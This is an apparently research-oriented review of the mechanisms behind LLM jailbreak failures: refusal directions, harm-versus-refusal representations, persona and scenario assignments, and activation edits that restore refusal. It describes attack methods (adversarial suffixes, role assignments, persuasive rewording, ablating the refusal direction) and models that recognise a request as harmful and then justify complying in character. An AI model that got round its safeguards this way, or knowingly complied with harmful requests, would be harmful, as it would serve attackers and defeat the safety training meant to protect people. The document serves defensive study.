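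*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) describes a way to test a stage model. The researchers divide a language model's work into seven states, including composing its reasoning and keeping track of rules. They label each adversarial prompt with the state it should disrupt, then compare measurements from that prompt and a clean version. The largest change should appear in the labeled state or one downstream of it. A large change in an earlier state would count against the label. The test is weak for prompts aimed at an early state because most other states are downstream, so a change in almost any state would count as a success.

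### A working list

The following list is for explaining a particular failure of a finished model. Each of its five entries leads to a prediction that someone could test without retraining the model.

Two candidate causes concern harm recognition. The model may not have recognized that the request was harmful, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a study of reasoning models that override their own safety judgment, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It concludes that lack of risk awareness is not the main problem.

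The other three concern what led the model to that point. In identity override, the model takes on an assigned character in place of its trained one. It may also be confused about whose instructions count, and give text an authority its source lacks. Or it may lose track of intent across turns, when no single message looks harmful but together they amount to a harmful request.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
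|---|---|---|
| Harm not recognised | Inside the model, the harmful request resembles a harmless one in the same framing. | The activations separate the two as clearly as they separate plain requests. |
| Harm recognised but not acted on | The activations still separate harmful from harmless requests, but the internal change that normally precedes a refusal is weak or missing. | The activations no longer separate them, even over the words of the request. |
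| Identity override | Refusals return when the prompt keeps its task and setting but drops the assigned character. | The model complies just as often without the character, or with one who would object to the request. |
| Confusion over whose instructions count | Compliance changes when the same words come from a different source, or seem to. | The source makes no difference, or the model identifies it correctly and obeys anyway. |
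| Intent lost across turns | The model refuses when a single message contains everything that the conversation spread out. | The model complies just as often with the single message. |

An observation in the last column is evidence against a cause but rarely rules it out, because a test can change more than one thing. For example, removing a character also shortens the prompt. Testing the first two predictions requires access to activations, but removing a character or putting a conversation into one message does not.

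A single failure can have more than one label from the list, because the entries describe it at different levels. The first two describe how far the model got towards refusing, and only one of them can apply to a given reply. The other three describe what disrupted that process, and each can occur with either of the first two. For example, if an assigned character leads a model to answer a request that it recognises as harmful, the failure should be labelled both identity override and harm recognised but not acted on. If an attacker spreads a request over ten innocent-looking messages and the model never registers the harm, the right labels are intent lost across turns and harm not recognised.

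*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that misreport a source. It deals with the same problem by using one taxonomy for the model's outputs and another for the reasoning behind them, because different reasoning can lead to the same output.

In the fictional assignment, the harm-related signal was strong at first but weakened just before the answer. This fits the explanation that the model recognised the harm but didn't act on it. But we don't know what weakened the signal, so identity override might also be correct. To find out, we would have to change the character while keeping the rest of the assignment fixed.

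Some failures need only one label. When a model follows an instruction hidden in a CV, confusion over whose instructions count could be the whole explanation. Adversarial strings found by automatic search may involve no character, no false source and only one turn. One can still ask whether the model recognised the harm, but the other three causes on the list do not explain the failure. In such a case, it is better to record the cause as unknown than to choose the nearest label.

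## Testing whether the model recognised the harm

The first two causes on the working list are that the model did not recognise the harm, and that it recognised the harm but did not act on it. Both can lead to the same reply, but they need different repairs.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm recognised** | Refusal works as intended, and nothing needs repair. | Recognition did not lead to refusal. More examples of what counts as harmful would probably not help, because training has to tie refusal to a signal the model already has. A monitor that reads this signal could catch the request in the meantime. |
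| **Harm not recognised** | The model refuses for another reason, such as an alarming word. The refusal may vanish when the wording changes, and harmless requests with the same word may get refused too. | The model missed the harm. Training has to cover the disguise, and a monitor that reads the model's own harm signal would miss the request as well. |

A model can refuse a request without recognising any harm in it, and this is easiest to see when the request is harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe Llama-3-8B-Instruct refusing to explain how to "strangle options" to make money (a strangle is a way of trading financial options). For most harmless requests that a model refused, its activations still resembled those for other harmless requests.

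Filling in the table for a given failure requires measuring whether the model recognised the harm separately from whether it refused. This is difficult because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a test meant to measure one can easily measure the other instead.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started from a simple comparison. Let h be the activations of one token at one layer. The refusal direction is

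r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

The researchers used 128 requests of each kind. They calculated a candidate r for every layer and every token between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. They then tested each candidate on further requests and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off without changing much else.

To switch refusal on, they added r to the activations at one layer. To switch it off, they removed whatever part of the activations pointed along r:

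h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · h measures how far h points in that direction. If h were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), removing the part of h along r̂ would leave (0, 4). The researchers removed this part at every layer and every token, so the model could no longer represent anything along r.

Removing the direction made 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, answer harmful requests that they otherwise refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

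The effect of removal varied with the model and the system prompt. When the researchers built the change permanently into Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines one jailbreak, a meaningless suffix that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. The test used 128 harmful requests, each run alone, with this adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction r for the requests alone and with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix they looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to r had shifted their attention from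 the request to the adversarial suffix. This is an unusually specific account of a failure, although it covers only one suffix and one small model.

It doesn't show whether the model still recognised the harm. Arditi and colleagues warned that r might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and the yoga reply is consistent with either reading. The choice of prompts doesn't determine which reading is correct. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes a direction computed from refused minus non-refused prompts, which is closer to refusal itself. But if most of the refused prompts are also harmful, this direction also mixes harm with refusal.

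### Pulling harm and refusal apart

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Deleting the markers between the user's text and the reply reduced refusal of plain harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B, and by about 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models. The request was the same, so the model seemed to turn information about the request into a refusal only at the markers.

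They therefore read activations at two places, the last token of the user's text and the last marker before the reply. At each place they computed a score:

score = (similarity to the average refused harmful request) − (similarity to the average accepted harmless request)

"Similarity" is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they point in unrelated directions. A positive score at the end of the user's text means the prompt looks more like a harmful request than a harmless one.

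At the end of the user's text, harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests on average, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, by contrast, requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them. The researchers concluded that models mainly encode harm at the end of the user's text and refusal at the last marker.

This is only a correlation. To test whether it is causal, the researchers computed a harm direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second, and added each to the activations for harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, the harm direction made the model refuse in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, but the harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

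Both directions can cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treated the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

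The test also worked in reverse. For a harmful request, subtracting the harm direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The results for the harm direction are more convincing, because a direction that only encouraged refusal should not produce "Certainly". The "No" after adding the refusal direction is weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same, because this direction may just favour negative words. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce affirmative answers, even though the requests had not become more harmful.

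### Which jailbreaks leave recognition in place

Zhao and colleagues then applied the harm score to jailbreaks that had succeeded. They used it as a detector, which labels a prompt harmful when the score at the end of the user's text is positive. The detector's accuracy on successful jailbreaks is therefore the share in which the harm reading survived:

| Successful jailbreaks still read as harmful | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
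|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Fixed template around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Suffixes seem to lower refusal while leaving the model's recognition of the harm largely intact, which fits what Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen 1.8B. Persuasion more often removes recognition of the harm, at least in the Llama models. This may be partly because persuasion rewrites the request, and the rewritten request can actually be less harmful than the original. Templates left recognition in place in both Llama models but in only about half of the cases in Qwen2, so we can't tell from the technique alone which cell of the table a failure belongs to.

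These percentages depend on using zero as the boundary. The researchers chose zero because it assigns each prompt to the nearer group, and they acknowledge that the best boundary may lie elsewhere. They also found that the detector can fail on kinds of request unlike those used to build it. This may be because harm directions vary with the kind of harm. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. A harm direction built from requests about violence could therefore miss a request about fraud.

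Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) had found earlier, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, that jailbreaks generally reduce a model's recognition of harm. They applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a harm direction from pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless version that ChatGPT had written using most of the same words. In most of the models, successful jailbreak prompts aligned less with this direction than plain harmful requests did.

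But Ball and colleagues took their main harm reading at the tag that ends the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already linked that position to refusal, so Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens. The harm reading still fell, but by less in three of the four models. The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because some of the fall in "perceived harmfulness" was probably a fall in refusal.

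The size of the drop in the harm reading also didn't predict which jailbreaks worked best. Prompts that hid the request among unrelated writing tasks reduced the reading most but did not have the highest success rates. In Qwen1.5 14B, a prompt that cast the model as an evil confidant reduced it relatively little but succeeded 96.88% of the time. If jailbreaks worked only by stopping the model from recognising harm, we would expect larger drops to go with higher success rates more closely than they did.

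Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a theoretical reason to expect failures in which recognition survives. Let g be the change to the input that moves the model most quickly from refusing towards answering. Some of g may also alter the model's reading of the harm. Subtracting that part leaves

escape direction = g − (part of g that alters the harm reading)

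If the choice between answering and refusing depends on anything besides the harm reading, a small change to the input can push the model towards answering while the harm reading stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that this remaining dependence splits exactly into contributions from different parts of the model. They argue that cancelling all these contributions conflicts with keeping the model useful for harmless requests. The proof assumes that the harm reading responds to a limited set of directions around each input, and that inputs can change smoothly, although real prompts change by whole tokens. It therefore shows how such failures can arise, but not how common they are.

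### Reading a single failure

A tester needs four prompts to place one failure in the table: the harmful request and a matched harmless one, each written both plainly and inside the adversarial framing. The harmless prompts are needed because a framing can shift activations regardless of the request inside it. If a story framing lowers the harm score of every request by the same amount, the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

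Suppose that, at the end of the user's text, the plain harmful request scores 0.30 and the harmless one −0.20, a gap of 0.50. Inside the framing, they score 0.15 and −0.25. The harmful request's score has halved, but the gap is still 0.40, or 80% of the original. If the gap at the last marker has shrunk to 10% of its original size, the natural reading is that the framing suppressed refusal even though the model still recognised the harm. The weakening that Chowdhury and colleagues found in the fictional assignment follows this pattern.

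In a plain request, the last token of the user's text is also the end of the request, but in a jailbreak it may belong to a suffix or to formatting instructions. Taking a second reading at the end of the harmful words shows whether the signal never appeared or faded later in the prompt.

### More than one refusal direction

A low reading on one refusal direction is less informative if the model has several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others. They used the difference between averages to generate example refusals and harmful answers, which served as targets for the search. Starting from a random direction, they adjusted it step by step until adding more of it made refusal more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

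The directions they found switched refusal on more reliably than the difference between averages did, and removing them did less damage to the model's performance on other tasks. On a test of truthfulness, for example, the loss of accuracy was 40% smaller on average.

The search then turned up whole regions of such directions, which the researchers call cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

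where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to each other. Every direction in the cone controls refusal, including the ones in between.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. Removing one may change how strongly the model represents the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are unaffected when another is removed, and found several that still control refusal. They take this as evidence that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

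*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer together. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core that governs whether the model refuses, plus features specific to each kind that shape how it refuses. This is compatible with the high similarity that Zhao and colleagues found between refusal directions, since their categories were all kinds of harm.

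A jailbreak may suppress one refusal direction and leave another untouched. If it works through a direction nobody measured, the measured refusal signal may not fall. A claim that "the refusal signal fell" should therefore specify the direction and layer, and ideally hold for more than one method of finding the direction.

### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

If successful jailbreaks shared one internal cause, a probe trained on some of them should detect the rest. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (The total exceeds 10,500 apparently because one method supplied twice as many attempts as the others.) The methods included role-play, altered spelling, long runs of example dialogues and strings found by automatic search.

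Every prompt went to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a grading model labelled the replies. Most methods rarely worked. The median success rate across methods ranged from 2% to 26%, depending on the model, while the success rate of the best method for each model ranged from 14% to over 90%.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed, using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Some probes were linear, meaning they used a weighted sum of the activations. Others were small neural networks, which can also detect combinations of features that a weighted sum can't. They trained the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. On new prompts made with the same jailbreak methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least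 70% accurate for the other two.

The probes were much less accurate on jailbreak methods absent from their training data. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time during training. Average accuracy on the omitted method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and accuracy on individual methods often fell below chance. Only Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training, averaged above 70% with every type of probe. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

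Unbalanced test sets could also explain part of the poor transfer, but not all of it. The left-out sets seem to have contained every attempt with a method, whatever its success rate. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures could then rank the prompts correctly and still score badly because it predicted too many successes. But Kirch, Field and Casper's earlier version of the paper, published in 2024, used balanced left-out sets and tested only Gemma-7B-IT. Accuracy still fell from 93% to 64% for the linear probe and from 87% to 59% for the neural network.

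The other, more troublesome explanation for poor transfer is that the probes may have learned only to identify the attack method. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that only identifies the method will predict success with 90% accuracy, but it will be useless on a third method. Activations do contain the information such a probe needs, since Kirch and colleagues and Ball and colleagues both found that prompts group by attack method. If this is what the probes learned, their poor transfer wouldn't tell us whether the methods work through the same mechanism.

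Kirch and colleagues partly address this by using the probes to change the models' behaviour. They shifted activations until the probe would predict success or failure, while limiting the damage to general ability. On 100 plain harmful requests, the unmodified models complied 21.0% of the time on average. Shifting towards success with the neural-network probe raised this to 41.0%, and shifting towards failure lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had weaker effects, with compliance rates of 27.8% and 15.2%. A probe that had learned only the names of methods would be unlikely to do this. Because the test used plain requests, it shows that these features affect compliance in general, but not that any particular jailbreak works by changing them.

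Ball and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. For each kind of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in the model's activations between the jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests. Subtracting this difference from successful jailbreaks of other kinds usually made the model refuse again. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every kind they tried, including meaningless suffixes.

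Both results can be true. Every successful jailbreak moves a model from refusing to answering, so the average difference between jailbroken and plain prompts probably includes that shift. Subtracting this difference pushes the model back towards refusal. The jailbreaks may share this last step but reach it in different ways. Evidence of a shared last step is useful for building a defence, but it can't explain why a particular prompt worked. Kirch and colleagues also caution that a universal feature may exist that their probes couldn't find.

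### Refusal in the first few words

A refusal is usually clear from its first words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its reply and has much less effect on what comes later. They call this shallow safety alignment. If a reply begins by agreeing, the training does little to turn it back into a refusal.

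This would explain why Wei and colleagues could get harmful answers from GPT-4 by dictating an agreeable opening. It also suggests a failure that the readings described so far could miss. The model may recognise the harm and have a normal refusal signal at the last marker, but then begin with the words the prompt dictates and continue from there. To check for this, a tester can remove only the instruction about the opening and see whether refusals return, or measure the refusal signal over the first tokens of the reply as well.

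Later work fits the idea that a model's refusals can be removed easily while its knowledge of harm stays in place. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score at the end of the user's text hardly changed. The training seems to have changed how the models responded to harm, with little effect on whether they recognised it. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal representation also stayed much the same, even though the models had largely stopped refusing. The training apparently changed something that neither measurement captured.

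Shallow training can't explain every failure. A persuasive prompt that stops the model from recognising a request as harmful does so before the reply begins. The explanation is also harder to apply to reasoning models, because their first words are in the reasoning trace, where some models note that a request is harmful before answering it.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

One objection to all these readings is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe might separate harmful from harmless requests by topic or vocabulary, while the model's refusals depend on something else. "Recognised but answered" would then be a misleading description, because the model never represented the harm in a form that could affect its response.

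Zhao and colleagues' test with the added question answers this objection well, because changing the harm direction changed the model's answer about harm. The test shows that the model can use this information when asked, but not that it does so when deciding whether to refuse. The much weaker effect of the harm direction on refusal in Llama-2 and Qwen2 suggests that the link between harm information and refusal varies. The researchers suspect that the harm signal is sometimes not enough to trigger a refusal.

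The fine-tuned models' readings stayed almost the same while their behaviour changed, so someone who relied on the readings would have wrongly predicted that the models would refuse.

Interventions need controls, because disturbing a model can stop a jailbreak for reasons unrelated to the direction being tested. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a random direction of the same size from the model's activations during successful jailbreaks, average success fell from 100% to between 57% and 71%. Some of the remaining replies no longer addressed the question. Editing a suspected direction therefore has to stop clearly more jailbreaks than editing a random one, and someone has to read the replies to check that they are refusals and not gibberish.

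If a well-controlled edit that adds a harm signal restores refusal, a stronger signal would have been enough to prevent the failure. But the failure may still have had a different cause, with the added signal only compensating for it.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the most capable current models. Zhao and colleagues studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and say their results may not hold for larger ones.

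### From the reading to the training

Each cell of the table suggests, but doesn't establish, one of Wei and colleagues' two causes in training. If the model didn't recognise the harm, the cause is probably mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training didn't cover requests in that form. If it recognised the harm and still answered, the cause may be competing objectives, meaning that the aim of following instructions outweighed the aim of refusing.

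The second match is less certain than the first. Ball and colleagues point out that mismatched generalization could also produce recognition without refusal, because a model may have learned what is harmful from a much wider range of text than its refusal training covered. Shallow safety training would produce the same result. Since three different training histories can leave the same pattern of activations, we can't tell them apart by reading the finished model's activations.

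The earlier test, in which a developer trains the model on refusals of requests in the form that caused the failure, is more informative with a harm score. If the model had missed the harm, both the score and the refusal rate should rise. If it had recognised the harm but never learned to refuse in that form, refusals should rise while the score stays about the same. The same should happen at first if the objectives compete, but a more insistent prompt should then bring the failure back. If the training was shallow, the model should still comply when its reply begins by agreeing, until the developer also trains it on replies that start to comply and then stop.

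## Testing whether an assigned identity displaced the model's own

When a model recognises a request as harmful but answers it anyway, something else in the prompt may have outweighed that recognition. If the prompt assigned the model a character, that character is an obvious possible cause. Under this explanation, called identity override, the model complies because compliance fits the character it has taken on.

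This explanation is correct only if the assigned character affects whether the model complies, and does so by displacing the trained character. The second condition is much harder to show, because a model may write what a villain would say simply because it was instructed to, and following instructions is part of its trained character.

Roleplay prompts usually contain more than a character, so two things other than the assigned identity could explain the failure. The fictional scenario may cause it by making the request look like part of an exercise or a story, whoever is speaking. Or the instructions on the answer's format may cause it, because a prompt that demands a report under set headings gives the model a document to fill in, and a refusal doesn't fit the headings.

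The test for identity override is to remove or replace the assigned character and keep the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the scenario or the format instructions caused the failure instead, this change should have little effect, and refusals should return when the responsible element is removed.

### Eight versions of one assignment

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four assignments that removed most refusals, but each added a persona, a scenario and closing instructions all at once. The personas were a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a red-team operator and a historian of security breaches. To separate the effects of the three parts, the researchers tested all eight combinations of them, with the wording and order unchanged, on 457 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart to each.

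These are the averages for harmful requests in three of the four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B):

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
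| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part raises harmful compliance much on its own, but any two together raise it a lot. When the fourth model, Qwen3-14B, is included, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points.

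These three figures understate the persona's importance because it was added to a prompt that already had two parts and usually worked, whereas the scenario and the instructions were each added to a prompt with only one. The table allows a fairer comparison. When added last, the persona contributes 14.4 points, the scenario 29.3 and the closing instructions 29.7. When added second, the persona contributes 24.5 or 31.2 points, depending on which part was already there, and the others contribute between 32.9 and 46.5. The persona has the smallest effect in both positions, but its effect is still substantial.

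The persona's effect is also the least certain. The grader, a language model, marked about 16% of the replies in this experiment as uncertain, and no one checked a representative sample by hand. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far each effect could move if every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the direction that changed it most. The effects of the scenario and the closing instructions would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9 points but stay positive. The persona's effect, measured at 12.4 points, could be anywhere from −26.5 to 46.3. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but we have to trust the grader's labels to conclude even that the persona's effect is positive.

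This isn't a full test of identity, for two further reasons. Deleting the persona can leave other hints of who is speaking, since a scenario about a military briefing implies an officer even if the prompt names none. The four characters are also all respectable professionals. A threat analyst has reasons to describe a threat, but nothing about the job suggests a willingness to do harm.

Three of the models received a system message only with plain requests. It told them they were helpful assistants, so leaving it out of the other prompts also removed a reminder of the trained character. The missing message probably explains little of the overall fall in refusal. Gemma's format accepts no system message, so neither version of its prompts had one, and its refusals on one set of requests still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. The full assignment also removed nearly all refusals in the eight-combination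 experiment, where the system message didn't vary.

### Editing the activations

Chowdhury and colleagues also put a number on the weakening of the harm-related signal inside the assignment. Let r be the average activations for plain harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts, and let d be the same difference when the assignment surrounds both. The score is

retention = (d · r) / (r · r)

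A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction. If r were (4, 0) and d were (1, 2), the score would be 4/16, or 0.25. The two kinds of request would still differ, but mostly in a new direction.

For requests that the models refused in plain form but not under the assigned identity, the score in late layers was 0.75–0.80 over the words of the request and 0.09–0.14 at the label that opens the assistant's turn. These figures cover one of the two sets of requests and the three models in the table above. When the models still refused under the assigned identity, the score at that label was higher, at 0.26–0.30.

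Part of the contrast between the request and the label is built in. A language model processes text from left to right, so closing instructions after the request can change the activations over the label but not those over the request. The pattern also fits all three explanations equally well, because a character, a scenario or a format could each weaken the signal before the answer.

The exploratory edit that restored refusals, which the researchers call repair, did not work for every model and assignment. With the best settings, Llama refused every request in the same set under all four assignments. In Qwen3-14B, repair restored nearly every refusal under the red-team and historical assignments but almost none under the military one.

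A more careful set of edits targeted one part of the assignment at a time. The researchers averaged the activations at the label with and without a given part, then shifted the activations towards the average without it, leaving the prompt alone. They chose the settings on one group of requests and tested them on 258 others. The changes in harmful compliance, in percentage points, were:

| Part whose internal effect the edit reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
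|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with closing instructions present | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Closing instructions, with scenario present | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona, with both others present | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Reversing the persona's internal effect barely changed compliance in three of the four models, which counts against identity override as the main explanation of these failures. However, edits to the scenario and the closing instructions also tended to do less when the persona was present, so the weak result for the persona may partly reflect redundancy in the prompt, with the other parts being enough to produce compliance.

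The scenario edit also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so much of its effect was a general increase in refusal. The edit did less harm to Gemma than this increase suggests, because Gemma's replies were already poor. In the military assignment, 81.8% of its unedited replies to harmless requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit at one layer, nearly all its replies contained a refusal, but the share that offered useful help rose from 9.3% to 43.4%.

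A narrower edit avoided this problem. In Llama, the researchers took the outputs of three attention heads from a run without the scenario and inserted them into a run of the same request with the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. But the grader judged that 31.4% of the unedited replies to harmless requests under this assignment contained harmful material. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the model drifted into harm, wrote ambiguous material about defence, or was misgraded. If the drift is real, the assignment was itself a request for harmful content, and a change of identity isn't needed to explain why the model produced it.

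They also tested what those three heads respond to, using prompts with no persona that told Llama either to carry out an activity or to analyse it. Llama refused every sampled request when told to carry out the activity, but complied harmfully with 53.1–81.2% when told to analyse it, depending on the wording. If these failures came from playing a part, we would expect them to be more common when the model was told to carry out the activity. The test used only 32 pairs of requests in one model. Moving the heads' outputs between two wordings of "analyse" also changed compliance, so the heads may not track the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Still, the failures here seem to come more from the detached style of an analyst's report than from immersion in a role.

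### Changing the character and keeping the task

Characters who would plainly help or plainly object are a stronger test than professional roles. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, matched 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels from paragons to villains, with five harmful tasks each. They ran every task alone, then with the character added, then with the task rewritten as a scene in the character's world. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the character, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the scene.

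These are the compliance rates when they added only the character:

| Model | Task alone | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 14.1% | 21.0% | 69.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 18.9% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 35.9% |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

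In the first three models, compliance depends heavily on the kind of character. A villain raises it by about 30 points or more, and a paragon lowers it. Adding the scene to a villain changes compliance much less, by −4 points in Qwen3-32B and +9 in DeepSeek. Chowdhury and colleagues found nearly the reverse, most likely because the characters were different. The baselines also differ. Qin and colleagues drew their tasks from a collection of persuasive adversarial prompts, so "task alone" was probably not a plain request.

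In Qwen3-32B, the assigned character had an effect on compliance that the choice of task can't explain. Qin and colleagues exchanged the tasks of paragons and villains to check whether the villains' tasks were simply easier to get answered. Villains complied 59% of the time with either set, while paragons complied with 27% of their own tasks and 18% of the villains'.

Results for the other two models in the table suggest that an assigned character doesn't just overwrite the trained one. Llama complied less as a villain than with no character, perhaps because an openly evil character makes it more cautious. Playing a villain hardly changed the compliance of CoSER-8B, which its developers trained for roleplay, but presenting the task as a scene raised it to 40.0%. In that model, the scenario explains the failure better than identity does. Even *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), the source of Qin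 and colleagues' characters, reports that models play villains less faithfully than heroes and attributes this to a conflict with safety training.

Qin and colleagues also had a language model read the reasoning traces of four models playing villains in the rewritten scenes. The four models noted in their traces that the request was harmful in 54.1–92.9% of cases, depending on the model. Three of them also argued, in around nine traces in ten, that the character would have to comply. The researchers call this pattern "knowing but doing". The fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly refused and rarely argued this way.

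They report that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model identified the harm first and then produced a justification. That figure looks too high. Qwen3-32B complied in 86.0% of villain cases but noted the risk in only 66.0%, so it could have identified the harm first in at most about 77% of its successes.

The traces support the claim that the character matters, but they may count against displacement. When a model writes that it must help to stay true to its role, it is describing a role it has to play. This resembles the actor with a script, but it also resembles competing objectives, where the instruction to stay in character conflicts with the training to refuse. A trace isn't a direct record of the computation, so it can't establish which description is right.

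### Measuring the trained character

Displacement would be easier to test if one could measure how far a model has moved from its trained character. A persona vector offers a way to do this for a single trait, such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, it is a difference between two averages, much like the refusal direction:

persona vector = (mean activations when the trait is present) − (mean activations when it is absent)

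A developer can monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations extend along this vector, or suppress it by subtracting a multiple of the vector from them while the model runs.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activations when it replies as its default character minus the average when it replies fully in an assigned role. A higher reading means that the model is closer to its trained character and further from a typical assigned one.

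To test whether the axis matters for jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply. With these prompts, models gave harmful answers 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions alone. Pushing activations towards the trained character substantially reduced harmful answers. Most of the new replies engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless instead of refusing, so the axis seems to do more than switch refusal on.

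A gentler edit acts only when the reading falls too low. Let v be the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the lowest reading allowed. The edited activations are

h′ = h − min(v · h − τ, 0) v

If τ is 5, the edit adds 3 units of v when the reading v · h is 2 and changes nothing when the reading is 7. In the two models that Lu and colleagues tested, the edit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on ability tests. They chose its settings partly based on results on these jailbreaks, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

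In one conversation, a prompt cast Qwen3-32B as a broker of inside information, and the model gave unethical advice. With the edit in place, the model still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. Accepting a role is therefore not enough to produce compliance, which seems to depend on how much the role displaces the model's trained character.

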